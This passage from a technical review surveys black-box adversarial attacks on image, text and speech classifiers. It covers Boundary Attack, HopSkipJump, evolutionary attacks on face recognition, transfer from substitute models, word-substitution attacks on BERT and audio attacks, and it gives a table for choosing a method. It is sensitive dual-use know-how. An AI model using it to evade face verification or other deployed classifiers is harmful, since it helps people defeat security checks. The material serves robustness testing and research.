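The starting image isn't an adversarial example, because a person wouldn't give it the seed's label either. It becomes one only if the search brings it within ε of the seed. Papers on these attacks therefore tend to report the distance reached after a given number of queries, not just a success rate.

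*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced the first such method that worked on large photographs, Boundary Attack. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random change and scale it to a small fraction of the current distance from the seed.
2. Adjust it so that the image moves sideways, staying at the same distance, and query the model.
3. If the image is still misclassified, move it slightly towards the seed and query again.
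4. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong. Otherwise, return to the previous one.

If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways moves, about half of them should leave the image misclassified. When far fewer do, the attack makes the moves smaller. It stops when the steps towards the seed are almost zero.

On ResNet-50, Boundary Attack's median squared change per colour value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack reached 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, and DeepFool, also white-box, reached 0.75 × 10⁻⁷. Boundary Attack's changes were thus about as small as those of methods that use gradients, but it took 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool ran the network 7 times and computed 37 gradients.

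Boundary Attack never uses gradients, so it can get past gradient masking. Defensive distillation makes a network's probabilities so extreme that its gradients vanish, and the fast gradient sign method failed completely against it. Boundary Attack still found adversarial examples, with perturbations about 8% larger than on the undefended network for handwritten digits and about 50% larger for CIFAR-10.

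### Reading the boundary's direction from labels

Boundary Attack discards every candidate that gets the correct label, although the label shows which side of the boundary that candidate is on. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both kinds of answer. Their method, HopSkipJump, repeats three operations:

1. Run a binary search along the line between the seed and the current misclassified image, stopping just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
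2. Query B tiny random changes u around that point and compute ĝ = 1/(B − 1) · Σ (φᵢ − φ̄) uᵢ, where φᵢ is 1 for a wrong label and −1 for the correct one, and φ̄ is their average.
3. Move the image in the direction ĝ, deeper into the misclassified region. The step starts at the current distance divided by √t in round t, and the attack halves it until the image is misclassified.

The next binary search then usually ends closer to the seed. Subtracting φ̄ reduces the random error when the point is slightly off the boundary and most of the labels are the same.

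Suppose the search on the four-input classifier, with weights (2, −1, 3, −2), starts with the change (−1, 1, 0, 0), which gives a margin of −2. Binary search finds the boundary a third of the way from the original input, where the change is (−1/3, 1/3, 0, 0). Its L2 length is 0.471, exactly twice that of the smallest change that reaches the boundary, 0.236.

- A tiny move along (1, 1, 1, −1) raises the margin, so the label is correct and φ is −1.
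- A tiny move along (1, −1, −1, 1) lowers it, so the label is wrong and φ is 1.

The estimate points along (0, −1, −1, 1), which has the wrong sign for the second input and is zero for the first. A step of 0.471 in that direction still lowers the margin to −1.09. The next binary search ends at a length of 0.246, within 5% of the minimum.

On a photograph, the estimate is much less accurate. If the boundary is flat and the number of queries B is much smaller than the number of input values d, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction is about √(2B/(πd)). For 100 queries and a 224-by-224 color photograph, this is about 0.02. Scores for the same 100 images would give about √(B/d), or 0.026. Once the search is at the boundary, estimating a direction from labels therefore takes only about 1.6 times as many queries as estimating it equally well from scores.

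Staying at the boundary takes extra queries, because the attack has to locate it precisely. HopSkipJump tests random changes whose length is 1/d of the current distance, and typically only about 1/√d of that length points across the boundary. Unless the binary search is accurate to about d^(−3/2) of the distance, nearly all the test images fall on the same side. For the photograph, a search this accurate takes 26 queries.

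The changes made in the tests are also too small to store in ordinary image files. At an L2 distance of 10, they alter each value by less than 0.000001, while the files store brightness in steps of about 0.004. The attack as published therefore needs a model that accepts unrounded numbers. It also requires that the same image always get the same label, and *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts it to classifiers whose labels vary at random.

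Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks at equal budgets. The table gives median L2 distances for ResNet classifiers.

| Test | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
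| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump's advantage is largest at small and medium query budgets. It uses 100√t queries to estimate the direction in round t, so 1,000 queries allow only about five rounds. Targeted attacks on ImageNet remain hard, since Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack reaches an average distance of 0.96.

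The L∞ version reached a median distance of 0.057 on ImageNet images after 1,000 queries. Square Attack, which uses scores, needed a median of 11 queries at a limit of 0.05 on the same kind of network. The two tests used different images, but the gap is very large. Part of it comes from the starting patterns, which a label-only tester can use too. The fresh random tile patterns that Meunier and colleagues tested fooled the network on many images without using scores. With an L∞ limit, it makes sense to try a few striped and tiled patterns before starting a boundary search.

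A search can also save queries by not locating the boundary exactly. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions by testing both at the same distance from the seed. If only one produces a wrong label, that direction is better. On the four-input classifier, the boundary is 0.471 away along (−1, 1, 0, 0) and 0.236 away along the best direction. Querying each direction once at a distance of 0.35 shows that the second is better, without two binary searches.

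### The evolutionary attack on face recognition

Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, attacked systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. The fitness of a candidate image is its distance from the original photograph, with an infinite penalty if the system gives the answer the attacker doesn't want.

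The attack keeps one parent and one child, and uses a covariance matrix with only its diagonal entries, as in the simpler form of CMA-ES. For each child it does the following:

1. Draw random noise on a 45-by-45 colour grid, using the covariance matrix to set how much each value varies.
2. Keep one value in twenty and set the rest to zero. Values that have varied more in past successes are more likely to stay.
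3. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph and add a small pull towards the original.
4. Query the system. If the child is still misclassified and is closer to the original, it replaces the parent, and the attack increases the variance of the values that changed most.

Dong and colleagues prove that the attack needs the pull in the third step. In a space with many dimensions, a random change is almost at right angles to the direction of the original, so it nearly always increases the distance. Without the pull, and with their step size and equal variances, the chance of an improvement is at most 40,000/n² for n input values. For a photograph of 112 by 112 pixels, this is less than one in 35,000. The attack adjusts the strength of the pull so that about one child in five succeeds.

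They measured the average squared error over 500 pairs of photographs. The table converts this error to L2 lengths for attacks meant to stop ArcFace, one of three recognition models, from recognizing the person.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 30.1 | 24.5 | 7.5 | 0.93 |
| Opt Attack | 23.8 | 14.3 | 9.9 | 1.93 |
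| Evolutionary attack | 10.3 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.78 |

Opt Attack uses binary searches to estimate how the distance to the boundary changes with direction. A label-only version of NES did worst because it needs about 1,000 queries per update. Each update makes 40 trials and uses 25 queries per trial to approximate a score from labels.

The evolutionary attack clearly performs best with few queries, but adapting the covariance matrix contributed little. Without the coarse grid or the selection of values, adaptation lowered the squared error on ArcFace at 10,000 queries from 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.8 × 10⁻⁴. Selecting one value in twenty uniformly at random lowered it to 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, and using the matrix to select them lowered it to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. Most of the improvement came from also searching on the coarse grid, which lowered the error to 0.52 × 10⁻⁴ in the full attack.

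Dong and colleagues also fooled Tencent's commercial face-verification service on ten pairs of photographs. The service returned a similarity score, which they reduced to a yes or no. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* had reported a similar test on the image service Clarifai, with its confidence scores hidden from the attack. Both attacks fooled commercial systems using only labels, although the systems themselves returned scores.

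### Choosing which pixels to keep

A label-only attack can also try to change as few pixels as possible. SparseEvo starts from a misclassified image and evolves a binary mask, in which a one keeps that image's pixel and a zero restores the seed's. It searches for a mask that has as few ones as possible and still gives a wrong label.

On the four-input classifier, suppose the starting change is (−1, 1, −1, 1), with a margin of −7. The mask (0, 0, 1, 0) restores three inputs and leaves a margin of −2, so changing one input is enough. The mask can't shrink that change, although a change of just over 1/3 would be enough. SparseEvo's results therefore depend heavily on the colours in the starting image.

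*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) compared SparseEvo with two alternatives. Pointwise restores values greedily, one test at a time. RLGPA restores groups of values and uses a small learned planner to choose the group sizes and the order of the tests. The table gives the median share of values still changed, on ResNet classifiers.

| Test | Queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
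| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 500 | 0.59% | 2.15% | 0.26% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 1,000 | 42.2% | 2.10% | 8.69% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2,000 | 22.4% | 1.81% | 0.85% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 5,000 | 0.16% | 0.23% | 0.04% |
| ImageNet, targeted | 20,000 | 65.6% | 0.70% | 0.34% |

SparseEvo is far better than Pointwise on targeted attacks but worse on untargeted ones. RLGPA has the lowest figure at every full budget, partly because its planner keeps learning from one image to the next. When Zhou and colleagues reset the planner for each CIFAR-10 image, the median rose from 24.5 changed values to 122.5, or about 4% of the image, which is more than SparseEvo changes.

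However, the planner may not be necessary. A simpler method uses a fixed rule, first testing the groups whose values have been easiest to restore so far. It reached a median of 25.5 and did not differ significantly from the planner. On this evidence, keeping a record of past tests works better than evolving a population of masks.

### Full populations at the boundary

The face-recognition attack had only one parent and one child. *EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024) uses a larger population in a HopSkipJump-style search. It draws 117 candidates around a boundary point and ranks them by distance to the seed. It then combines their changes into one direction, reversing those that produced the correct label. It adapts a diagonal covariance matrix from round to round and uses binary search to bring the image back to the boundary.

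The table shows average L2 distances over 50 ImageNet images, all starting from random noise.

| Network | Attack | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 30,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | EvolBA | 23.9 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| | HopSkipJump | 19.2 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| | Boundary Attack | 65.5 | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| Inception-v3 | EvolBA | 21.5 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| | HopSkipJump | 50.3 | 41.2 | 31.5 |
| | Boundary Attack | 75.7 | 8.6 | 2.1 |
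| ViT | EvolBA | 29.0 | 6.7 | 3.1 |
| | HopSkipJump | 21.4 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| | Boundary Attack | 72.2 | 9.9 | 3.7 |

EvolBA and HopSkipJump perform similarly on ResNet-50 and ViT. They differ greatly on Inception-v3 because HopSkipJump failed there, since even Boundary Attack did much better. These results are averages, so HopSkipJump's poor result could come from some images where the search got stuck.

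The starting image matters mainly when few queries are available. Tajima and Ono also tried replacing the seed's fine detail with detail from a fractal pattern, just enough to change the label. On Inception-v3, the better of the two patterns lowered EvolBA's average distance at 2,000 queries from 21.5 to 12.2. By 30,000 queries, both versions averaged 1.85.

A bad start may do more lasting harm to a targeted attack. Chen and colleagues warn that HopSkipJump can get trapped when it starts from an arbitrary image of the target class. Separate runs can also find different perturbations. Ten runs of Boundary Attack on one image converged on two, both about the same size.

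### No attack is best on every network

In *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, Duwe, Münz and Hoos studied how much an attack's performance varies between networks. Their method, DACES, is a CMA-ES attack that starts at the seed and uses a population of 23 candidates. It widens the spread of candidates every generation until the model misclassifies one, then begins the normal search.

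To save queries, DACES at first submits only the candidate closest to the seed. Once that candidate has received the correct label, the attack submits the six closest, and when most of those six also get the correct label, it submits all 23 candidates. This allows 80% more generations for the same query budget.

They ran five attacks for 30,000 queries on 200 images per network. The measure below adds up the length of the perturbation over the whole run, so an attack does better if it shrinks the perturbation quickly and ends with a small one. Figures are in thousands, and lower is better. CGBA searches along a semicircle between the seed and the boundary, and Triangle Attack uses triangles in a similar way.

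| ImageNet network | DACES | HopSkipJump | CGBA | Triangle Attack | Face-recognition attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 108 | 123 | 378 | 191 | 214 |
| ResNet-101 | 114 | 130 | 435 | 203 | 218 |
| VGG-16 | 90 | 85 | 79 | 162 | 161 |
| ViT | 214 | 218 | 103 | 381 | 380 |
| Average, with three adversarially trained networks | 146 | 186 | 304 | 257 | 255 |

CGBA is the best attack on VGG-16 and ViT and the worst on the two ResNets, so a tester who tried only CGBA would greatly overestimate the ResNets' robustness.

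DACES has the best average on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-100, despite the claim in the paper's abstract. In the paper's own CIFAR-100 results, where lower is better, CGBA averaged 32, HopSkipJump 36 and DACES 41. On the three convolutional networks in that test, HopSkipJump's figures were less than a third of those for DACES.

Running several attacks and keeping the smallest perturbation for each image is safer than relying on any one of them. On ImageNet, Duwe and colleagues got an average L2 length of 1.44 this way with all five attacks, and 2.26 without DACES. However, running five attacks takes five times as many queries.

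### Attacking a substitute instead

If the target allows few queries or none, the tester can do most of the work on a substitute model. Papernot and colleagues showed in 2017 how to build one from the target's own labels:

1. Collect a small set of inputs of the kind the target classifies, and submit them to get labels.
2. Train a substitute on the labelled inputs.
3. Generate synthetic inputs, have the target label them too, and train the substitute again.
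4. Attack the substitute using its gradients, and submit the result to the target.

Nearly all the queries go into training the substitute model, so each further adversarial example takes only one query to check. A boundary search needs a new set of queries for every seed. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* noted in 2017 that the substitute method worked well on handwritten digits, where images of the same class look much alike, but that no one had yet shown it working on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

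The substitute doesn't have to learn from the target. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) notes that adversarial examples can transfer between networks with very different structures if their training data are similar.

The four-input classifier shows why a rough copy can be enough. Suppose the target's weights are (2, −1, 3, −2) and the substitute's are (1, −2, 2, −1). The substitute has the right signs despite the wrong sizes, so moving every input by ε against its signs lowers the target's margin by the full 8ε. If the substitute also had the wrong sign for the second input, the margin would fall by only 6ε, and the label would flip at ε = 0.167 instead of 0.125.

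With many inputs, even weak agreement between the two models makes a transferred attack much more effective. If all the weights for a photograph are the same size and the models agree on 60% of the signs, the transferred change has 20% of the greatest possible effect, compared with about 0.26% for a typical random pattern. It needs an ε five times as large to match a white-box attack, which is why transfer often fails at a small ε and succeeds at a larger one.

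Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the agreement to models learning similar weights when trained on the same task. Szegedy and colleagues measured higher transfer rates when the networks shared training data, which fits this explanation, although real networks are not linear.

Targeted transfer is harder because the perturbation must have the right effect on every class at once. Suppose an attacker wants the earlier image, with logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox, to be labelled "fox". On the substitute, the perturbation lowers cat by 1.0 and raises fox by 1.0, so fox has the highest logit, 1.1. On the target model, it might have only 60% of the intended effect and also raise dog by 0.5. The logits become 1.4, 1.5 and 0.7, so the label changes to "dog", which is enough for an untargeted attack but not for this one.

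### Several substitutes at once

Attacking several substitutes together helps because their individual peculiarities partly cancel. Suppose the gradients of any two models, including the target, have a cosine of ρ. The average gradient of K substitutes then has a cosine with the target's gradient of

ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

If ρ is 0.1, one substitute gives 0.10, four give 0.18 and ten give 0.23. Adding more substitutes cannot raise the value above √ρ, which is 0.32. The gain is smaller if the substitutes resemble one another more than they resemble the target, so four unrelated networks should do better than four versions of the same one.

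*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* cites success rates of up to 100% for ensembles in some settings. It also reports that training the target on adversarial examples made with several other models defended against nearly all the attacks in a 2017 competition. However, GenAttack's direct search succeeded against a similarly trained network, so an attack's failure to transfer is weak evidence that a model is robust.

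### Letting queries correct the substitute

A hybrid attack takes directions from a substitute model and uses the target's labels to check them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Brunner, 2022) further develops one such method, Biased Boundary Attack, which keeps the basic loop of Boundary Attack but changes how it draws candidates. It mixes smooth random noise with the substitute's gradient and favours pixels where the current image still differs from the seed. If the substitute's gradient produces a bad candidate, the search uses the target's label to reject it.

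By the earlier formula, estimating a direction with a cosine of 0.1 on a photograph takes about 2,400 label queries. A substitute model whose gradient has that cosine with the target's gives an equally accurate direction at every step without any queries. A coarse grid reduces this advantage because estimating the direction from labels then takes fewer queries.

Chen and colleagues agree that the bias greatly reduces the number of queries, but object that the attack then depends on transfer. It depends less on transfer than a pure transfer attack does, because every candidate still contains random noise, so the search can still make progress with a poor substitute, only more slowly.

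### Choosing a method

These starting points assume an image classifier without a defence that detects repeated, similar queries.

| Answers available | Goal and budget per image | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Untargeted, up to 10,000 queries | Square Attack |
| Scores | Targeted, or more than 10,000 queries | CMA-ES on a coarse grid, or the Parsimonious attack |
| Labels | Under 1,000 queries | Striped and tiled patterns at ±ε, then examples from substitutes |
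| Labels | 1,000 to 30,000 queries | HopSkipJump for small images, DACES for large ones |
| Labels | Few changed pixels | RLGPA, or its fixed rule if there are only a few images to attack |
| None | A single attempt | Several unrelated substitutes attacked together, using the whole limit |

With label-only access, submitting a transferred example first is worthwhile even when the query budget is large. It takes one query, and if the target misclassifies the image, a boundary search can start from that image instead of from noise. For targeted attacks with a large budget, searching from several starting images is better than one very long run, because extra queries may not free a search that is already stuck.

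## Changes that keep the meaning of text, sound and images

The image attacks described so far keep the true label by limiting the size of δ. This doesn't work for a sentence or a program. The word "terrible" can't be changed by 0.03 as a pixel value can, and a program may not run if a few of its bytes are altered. Attacks on these inputs instead limit which edits the search may make.

### Rules in place of norms

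A text classifier turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that often has 300 entries. An attacker could shift those numbers slightly, but the result would almost never be the embedding of a real word. So the search has to swap whole words, and a reader can see every swap.

In text, a cap on the share of words changed works like an L0 limit, and a cap on the distance between each word's embedding and its replacement's works like an L∞ limit. Neither cap guarantees that the text keeps its meaning, because words that appear in similar contexts, such as "summer" and "winter", can have similar embeddings.

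Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sort the rules for edited text into four kinds: the text must keep its meaning, stay grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, or look unaltered. Which of these matter depends on the task. For example, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer when a classifier has to tell modern English from early modern English.

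### A genetic algorithm for sentences

Some of the researchers behind GenAttack also adapted the genetic algorithm to text. In the attack that Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) describe in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, a mutation replaces one word:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. Find its eight nearest neighbours in an embedding that pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. Drop any that are more than 0.5 away.
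3. Try each remaining word in the sentence, and keep the four that a language model rates as fitting the context best.
4. Query the classifier with each of the four versions, and keep the one that gives the target label the highest probability.

The attack makes its first population from 60 separate mutations of the original text. As in GenAttack, each new generation keeps the fittest candidate and fills the other places with children of parents chosen by fitness. A child takes the word at each position from either parent with equal probability, and the attack then mutates the child once. The search stops after 20 generations, which takes almost 5,000 queries if every mutation uses all four of its queries.

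Crossover is simple here because all candidates have the same number of words. If one parent has replaced "terrible" and the other has replaced "kids", a quarter of their children inherit both changes. However, the language model checks a word only when a mutation inserts it, so crossover can combine replacements that don't fit together.

The distance rule also seems to apply to the word currently in the sentence, not the original one, so replacing a word twice could leave it 1.0 away from the original. The version in *TextAttack* (2020), a software library of text attacks, avoids this by never changing the same word twice.

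One film review in the experiments began "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors." The attack changed the first two uses of "terrible" to "horrific" and the third to "horrifying". Later in the review, it changed "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". These changes moved the classifier's prediction from negative with 78.0% confidence to positive with 59.8% confidence.

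The attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 film reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average, with a cap of 20%. Applying the same mutations greedily, without a population, succeeded on 52%. Alzantot and colleagues also attacked a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, and succeeded on 70% of 500 pairs with 23% of the words changed. The sentences the attack could edit averaged nine words, so a cap of 25% typically allowed two changes.

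Twenty volunteers then labelled 100 of the edited reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. They also rated how much each review had changed, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average rating was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues call this a small difference, although it is close to the middle of the scale.

### Particle swarms and longer word lists

Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, changed both the list of replacement words and the search. Their replacements come from HowNet, a database that describes word meanings using about 2,000 basic units called sememes. One word can replace another if they are the same part of speech and share a sense with identical sememes. This gives 11 to 14 replacements per word on average, compared with three or four from embeddings or a thesaurus. For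 a sentence with ten replaceable words, going from three alternatives per word to eleven raises the number of possible sentences from about a million to about 62 billion.

Their search is particle swarm optimization, in which every candidate moves towards the best version it has found so far and the best that any candidate has found. For each word, the attack updates a number called the velocity:

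v ← ωv + (1 − ω)[I(p, x) + I(g, x)]

Here x is the current word, p is the word in the candidate's own best version, and g is the word in the best version overall. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search. When a candidate moves towards one of these best versions, it copies each word from that version with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

The paper sets I to 1 when two words match and −1 when they differ, but these signs are probably reversed. If v starts at zero and ω is 0.8, a word that differs from both best versions has a 40% chance of changing to match. A word that already matches has a 60% chance of being copied, which changes nothing. Reversing the signs would make the candidates more likely to move towards the best versions.

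The table shows success rates against BERT, a widely used language network, with 60 candidates and 20 rounds for both population methods.

| Word list | Search | Long film reviews | Short film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and language model | Genetic | 87.5% | 66.2% | 44.3% |
| Thesaurus | Greedy | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| Thesaurus | Genetic | 92.9% | 78.4% | 56.0% |
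| Thesaurus | Particle swarm | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |
| Sememes | Greedy | 80.5% | 74.8% | 66.3% |
| Sememes | Particle swarm | 98.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |

The table leaves out genetic search with sememes and particle swarm search with embeddings because the paper reports identical rates for these two combinations in all six of its tests. At least one set is probably a copying error.

With the thesaurus, the particle swarm beat the genetic algorithm by 2.5 to 6.6 percentage points. Switching the particle swarm from the thesaurus to sememes added another 2.5 to 16.3 points, so the word list mattered at least as much as the choice between the two algorithms.

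A longer list can also include more bad replacements. Paid annotators gave the original label to 90.0% of the unedited short reviews, compared with 72.0% of the particle swarm's examples against BERT and 74.5% of the genetic algorithm's. In one example, the genetic algorithm changed "one of the worst films" to "one of the biggest films", which removes the criticism.

Zang and colleagues also let the genetic algorithm use more neighbours, at up to twice the distance. Its success rate on the short reviews rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of examples that kept their label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels.

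### How much survives stricter rules

Word lists often give unsuitable replacements because they ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses. Zang and colleagues found that the embedding method gave "shoemaker" as a replacement for "pie", perhaps because a cobbler can be a dessert or a person who mends shoes. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) examined four common substitution methods and found that many of their replacements were ungrammatical or changed the meaning.

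Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints on TextFooler, a greedy attack that replaces the most influential words first. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between the original and edited sentences, and added a grammar checker. People then agreed, on average, that the edits kept the meaning, but the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across five datasets.

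They also compared the two search methods under identical rules, using short film reviews.

| Rules | Search | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | Greedy | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's own | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | Greedy | 10.6% | 27 |
| Stricter | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic algorithm finds slightly more adversarial examples than the greedy search but takes 42 to 164 times as many queries. A tester with a limited budget should start with the greedy search, then use the genetic algorithm only on the texts where the first search fails.

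The genetic attack can change some of a text's meaning without changing the label people give it, as when an edited review is less faithful to the original but still clearly negative. In the study by Morris and colleagues, people gave the attack's edits an average of 2.70 out of 5 for preserving meaning. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) found that people still gave the correct label to 84.2% of examples from a faster version of the attack, not significantly below the 88.8% for unedited texts.

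The particle swarm did less well in their survey of 378 people, who labelled only 63.5% of its examples correctly. Two attacks that use a language model to suggest replacements did even worse, at 55.4% each. Many of the texts behind these attacks' high success rates therefore have a doubtful true label.

The genetic attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) chooses replacement words by looking at up to four words on either side. It lowered one film-review classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, an attack success rate of about 92%, but changed 21% of the words. It lowered BERT's accuracy on news articles only from 95.1% to 73.2%.

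The attack sometimes replaced "the" with "per", and swapped Melbourne for other Australian cities. Changing the city changes the meaning of a news story, even though the story may still belong under "sports". Singh and colleagues measured similarity with software and got average scores of 0.83 to 0.88, well below the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues chose, although the scores may not be directly comparable.

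When an attacker can see only the label, nothing shows which word replacements are helping until the label changes. *PivotAttack* (2026) therefore starts by finding a small set of words that keep the label stable even when other words change, then replaces only the words in that set. *LBA* (2026) uses a fixed number of queries to search for text that changes the label while staying as fluent and as similar to the original as possible.

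### Speech

Digital audio is a list of numbers, usually 16,000 per second for speech, so an attack can limit the norm of its changes. A norm limit matches human hearing poorly, though, because noise that loud speech would cover is obvious during a pause. A speech recogniser also returns a transcript rather than a single label, so a targeted attack has to make it output a whole phrase.

*Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues, 2018) attacks DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser that gives a probability to every letter and to a blank for each short slice of time. The attack's fitness function is based on the CTC loss, the negative logarithm of the total probability of all sequences that spell the target phrase after repeated letters are merged and blanks are removed.

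Suppose a clip has two slices, where "a" has a probability of 0.6 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and the blank has the remaining probability in each. Three sequences spell "a": "a" twice, "a" then a blank, and a blank then "a". Their probabilities are 0.18, 0.42 and 0.12, which add up to 0.72, so the loss is 0.33. The loss can fall long before the transcript changes, so it can guide the search, but calculating it requires the letter probabilities as well as the transcript.

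*Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) describes an attack in which a genetic algorithm keeps the best clips and applies crossover and mutation until the transcript is close to the target. A second stage then estimates gradients to complete the attack. After 3,000 generations, the attack produced the target phrase in 35% of cases, and the transcripts were 89.25% similar to the target on average. The altered audio was 94.6% similar to the original, but that number alone doesn't show whether a listener would notice the change.

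Multi-objective search treats the transcript and the sound as separate goals. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (2018) compares transcripts by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one into another. It compares sounds by the distance between their MFCCs, which summarize how a clip's energy is spread across the frequency bands that people hear. Edit distance can be computed from the transcripts alone, but it stays the same until the transcript changes. *Adjust-free adversarial example generation in speech recognition using evolutionary multi-objective optimization* (Ishida and Ono, 2020) also takes a multi-objective approach.

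A later attack combines CMA-ES with cooperative co-evolution, which splits a large problem into groups of values and evolves each group separately. Splitting the problem makes sense for sound because a full covariance matrix for one second of speech would have 128 million distinct entries. *Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems* (2022), an overview that covers this attack, concludes that evolutionary methods are strong but still need many queries.

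### Files and graphs

Edits to a program must preserve what it does, because the label describes its behaviour. Edits to a graph must preserve some structure. A molecule, for example, is a graph of atoms and bonds, and it must still be chemically possible after editing. Dong and colleagues note that evolutionary search can handle programs and other structured objects if mutation and crossover suit their form.

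Crossover can easily break a rule that both parents satisfy. Suppose a graph has the links A–B and C–D, and every node must keep its number of links. Replacing them with A–D and C–B is allowed. But a child that takes A–B from the original graph and A–D from the edited one leaves A with two links and C with none. The search therefore has to check every candidate at every step, and repair or discard any that break the rule. Checking before submitting a candidate also saves a query.

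Checking a graph's structure is usually quick and exact, but checking a program's function is harder. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same way, so a tester has to compare the edited program's behaviour with the original's on a set of tests. An edit can pass every test and still break something the tests don't cover.

### Changing the weather

A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone adds snow, even though nearly every pixel may have changed a lot. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, search for changes like this by evolving written instructions for an image editor:

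1. A language model that can read images proposes three edits to the photograph: one to the background, one to the weather, and one to materials or colours.
2. The image editor carries out each instruction, and the attack uses the classifier's scores to calculate the margin.
3. The attack adds the other instructions to the best one in turn, keeping each addition that improves the margin.
4. The language model sees which instructions did well or badly and proposes three more.

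The language model serves as the mutation operator, and joining instructions works similarly to crossover. When an edited image fools the classifier, the language model compares it with the original and rejects it if the main subject has changed or the scene looks implausible.

With at most 100 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 77.9% to 97.7% of images across eight ImageNet classifiers. Successful runs took 6 to 14 queries on average. The two highest rates, 95.9% and 97.7%, were against the two adversarially trained networks, so training on small pixel changes evidently doesn't protect a network against a new background or fog.

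An instruction can also be more useful to a developer than a pattern of pixel noise, because it describes a weakness in words and the developer can try it on other photographs. Song and colleagues applied their instructions to 50 new photographs from each of 430 classes. With instructions found using one network, eleven networks misclassified an average of 43% of the photographs. That figure seems to include photographs the networks would have misclassified anyway. A version of the attack without the guided search reached 31%, so the search added about 12 percentage points.

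Guaranteeing that an image keeps its original class is harder with these edits than with a small ε. ImageNet has separate classes for many dog breeds, and changing a dog's coat colour may change its breed. A new background can also contain an object from another class, which makes the classifier's answer partly right. Song and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the classifier chose a class named in the instruction, but an edit can add an object that the instruction doesn't name. They also relied on the same language model to write the instructions and check the images.

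### Searching inside an image generator

Another way to find unusual but realistic inputs is to search the numbers that an image generator starts from. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) uses generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images resembling their training data. Each generator takes a class, such as "3" or "airplane", and a list of random numbers called a latent vector. The list has 100 numbers for handwritten digits and 80 for CIFAR-10 objects.

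A genetic algorithm evolves the latent vectors, using crossover and random mutations. The more successful of its two fitness functions is

f = (1 − |p₁ − p₂|) + (1 − p_k)

where p₁ and p₂ are the classifier's two highest probabilities and p_k is the probability of the requested class. Up to 35% of the generated digits and 75% of the generated objects fooled the classifier. These are shares of all the images produced during the search, which has no seed inputs, so they aren't comparable with attack success rates.

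With the same number of evaluations, the genetic algorithm found 28% more misclassified digits and 36% more misclassified objects than a local search with restarts. The paper reports 22% and 27% because it divides the difference by the genetic algorithm's total instead of the local search's.

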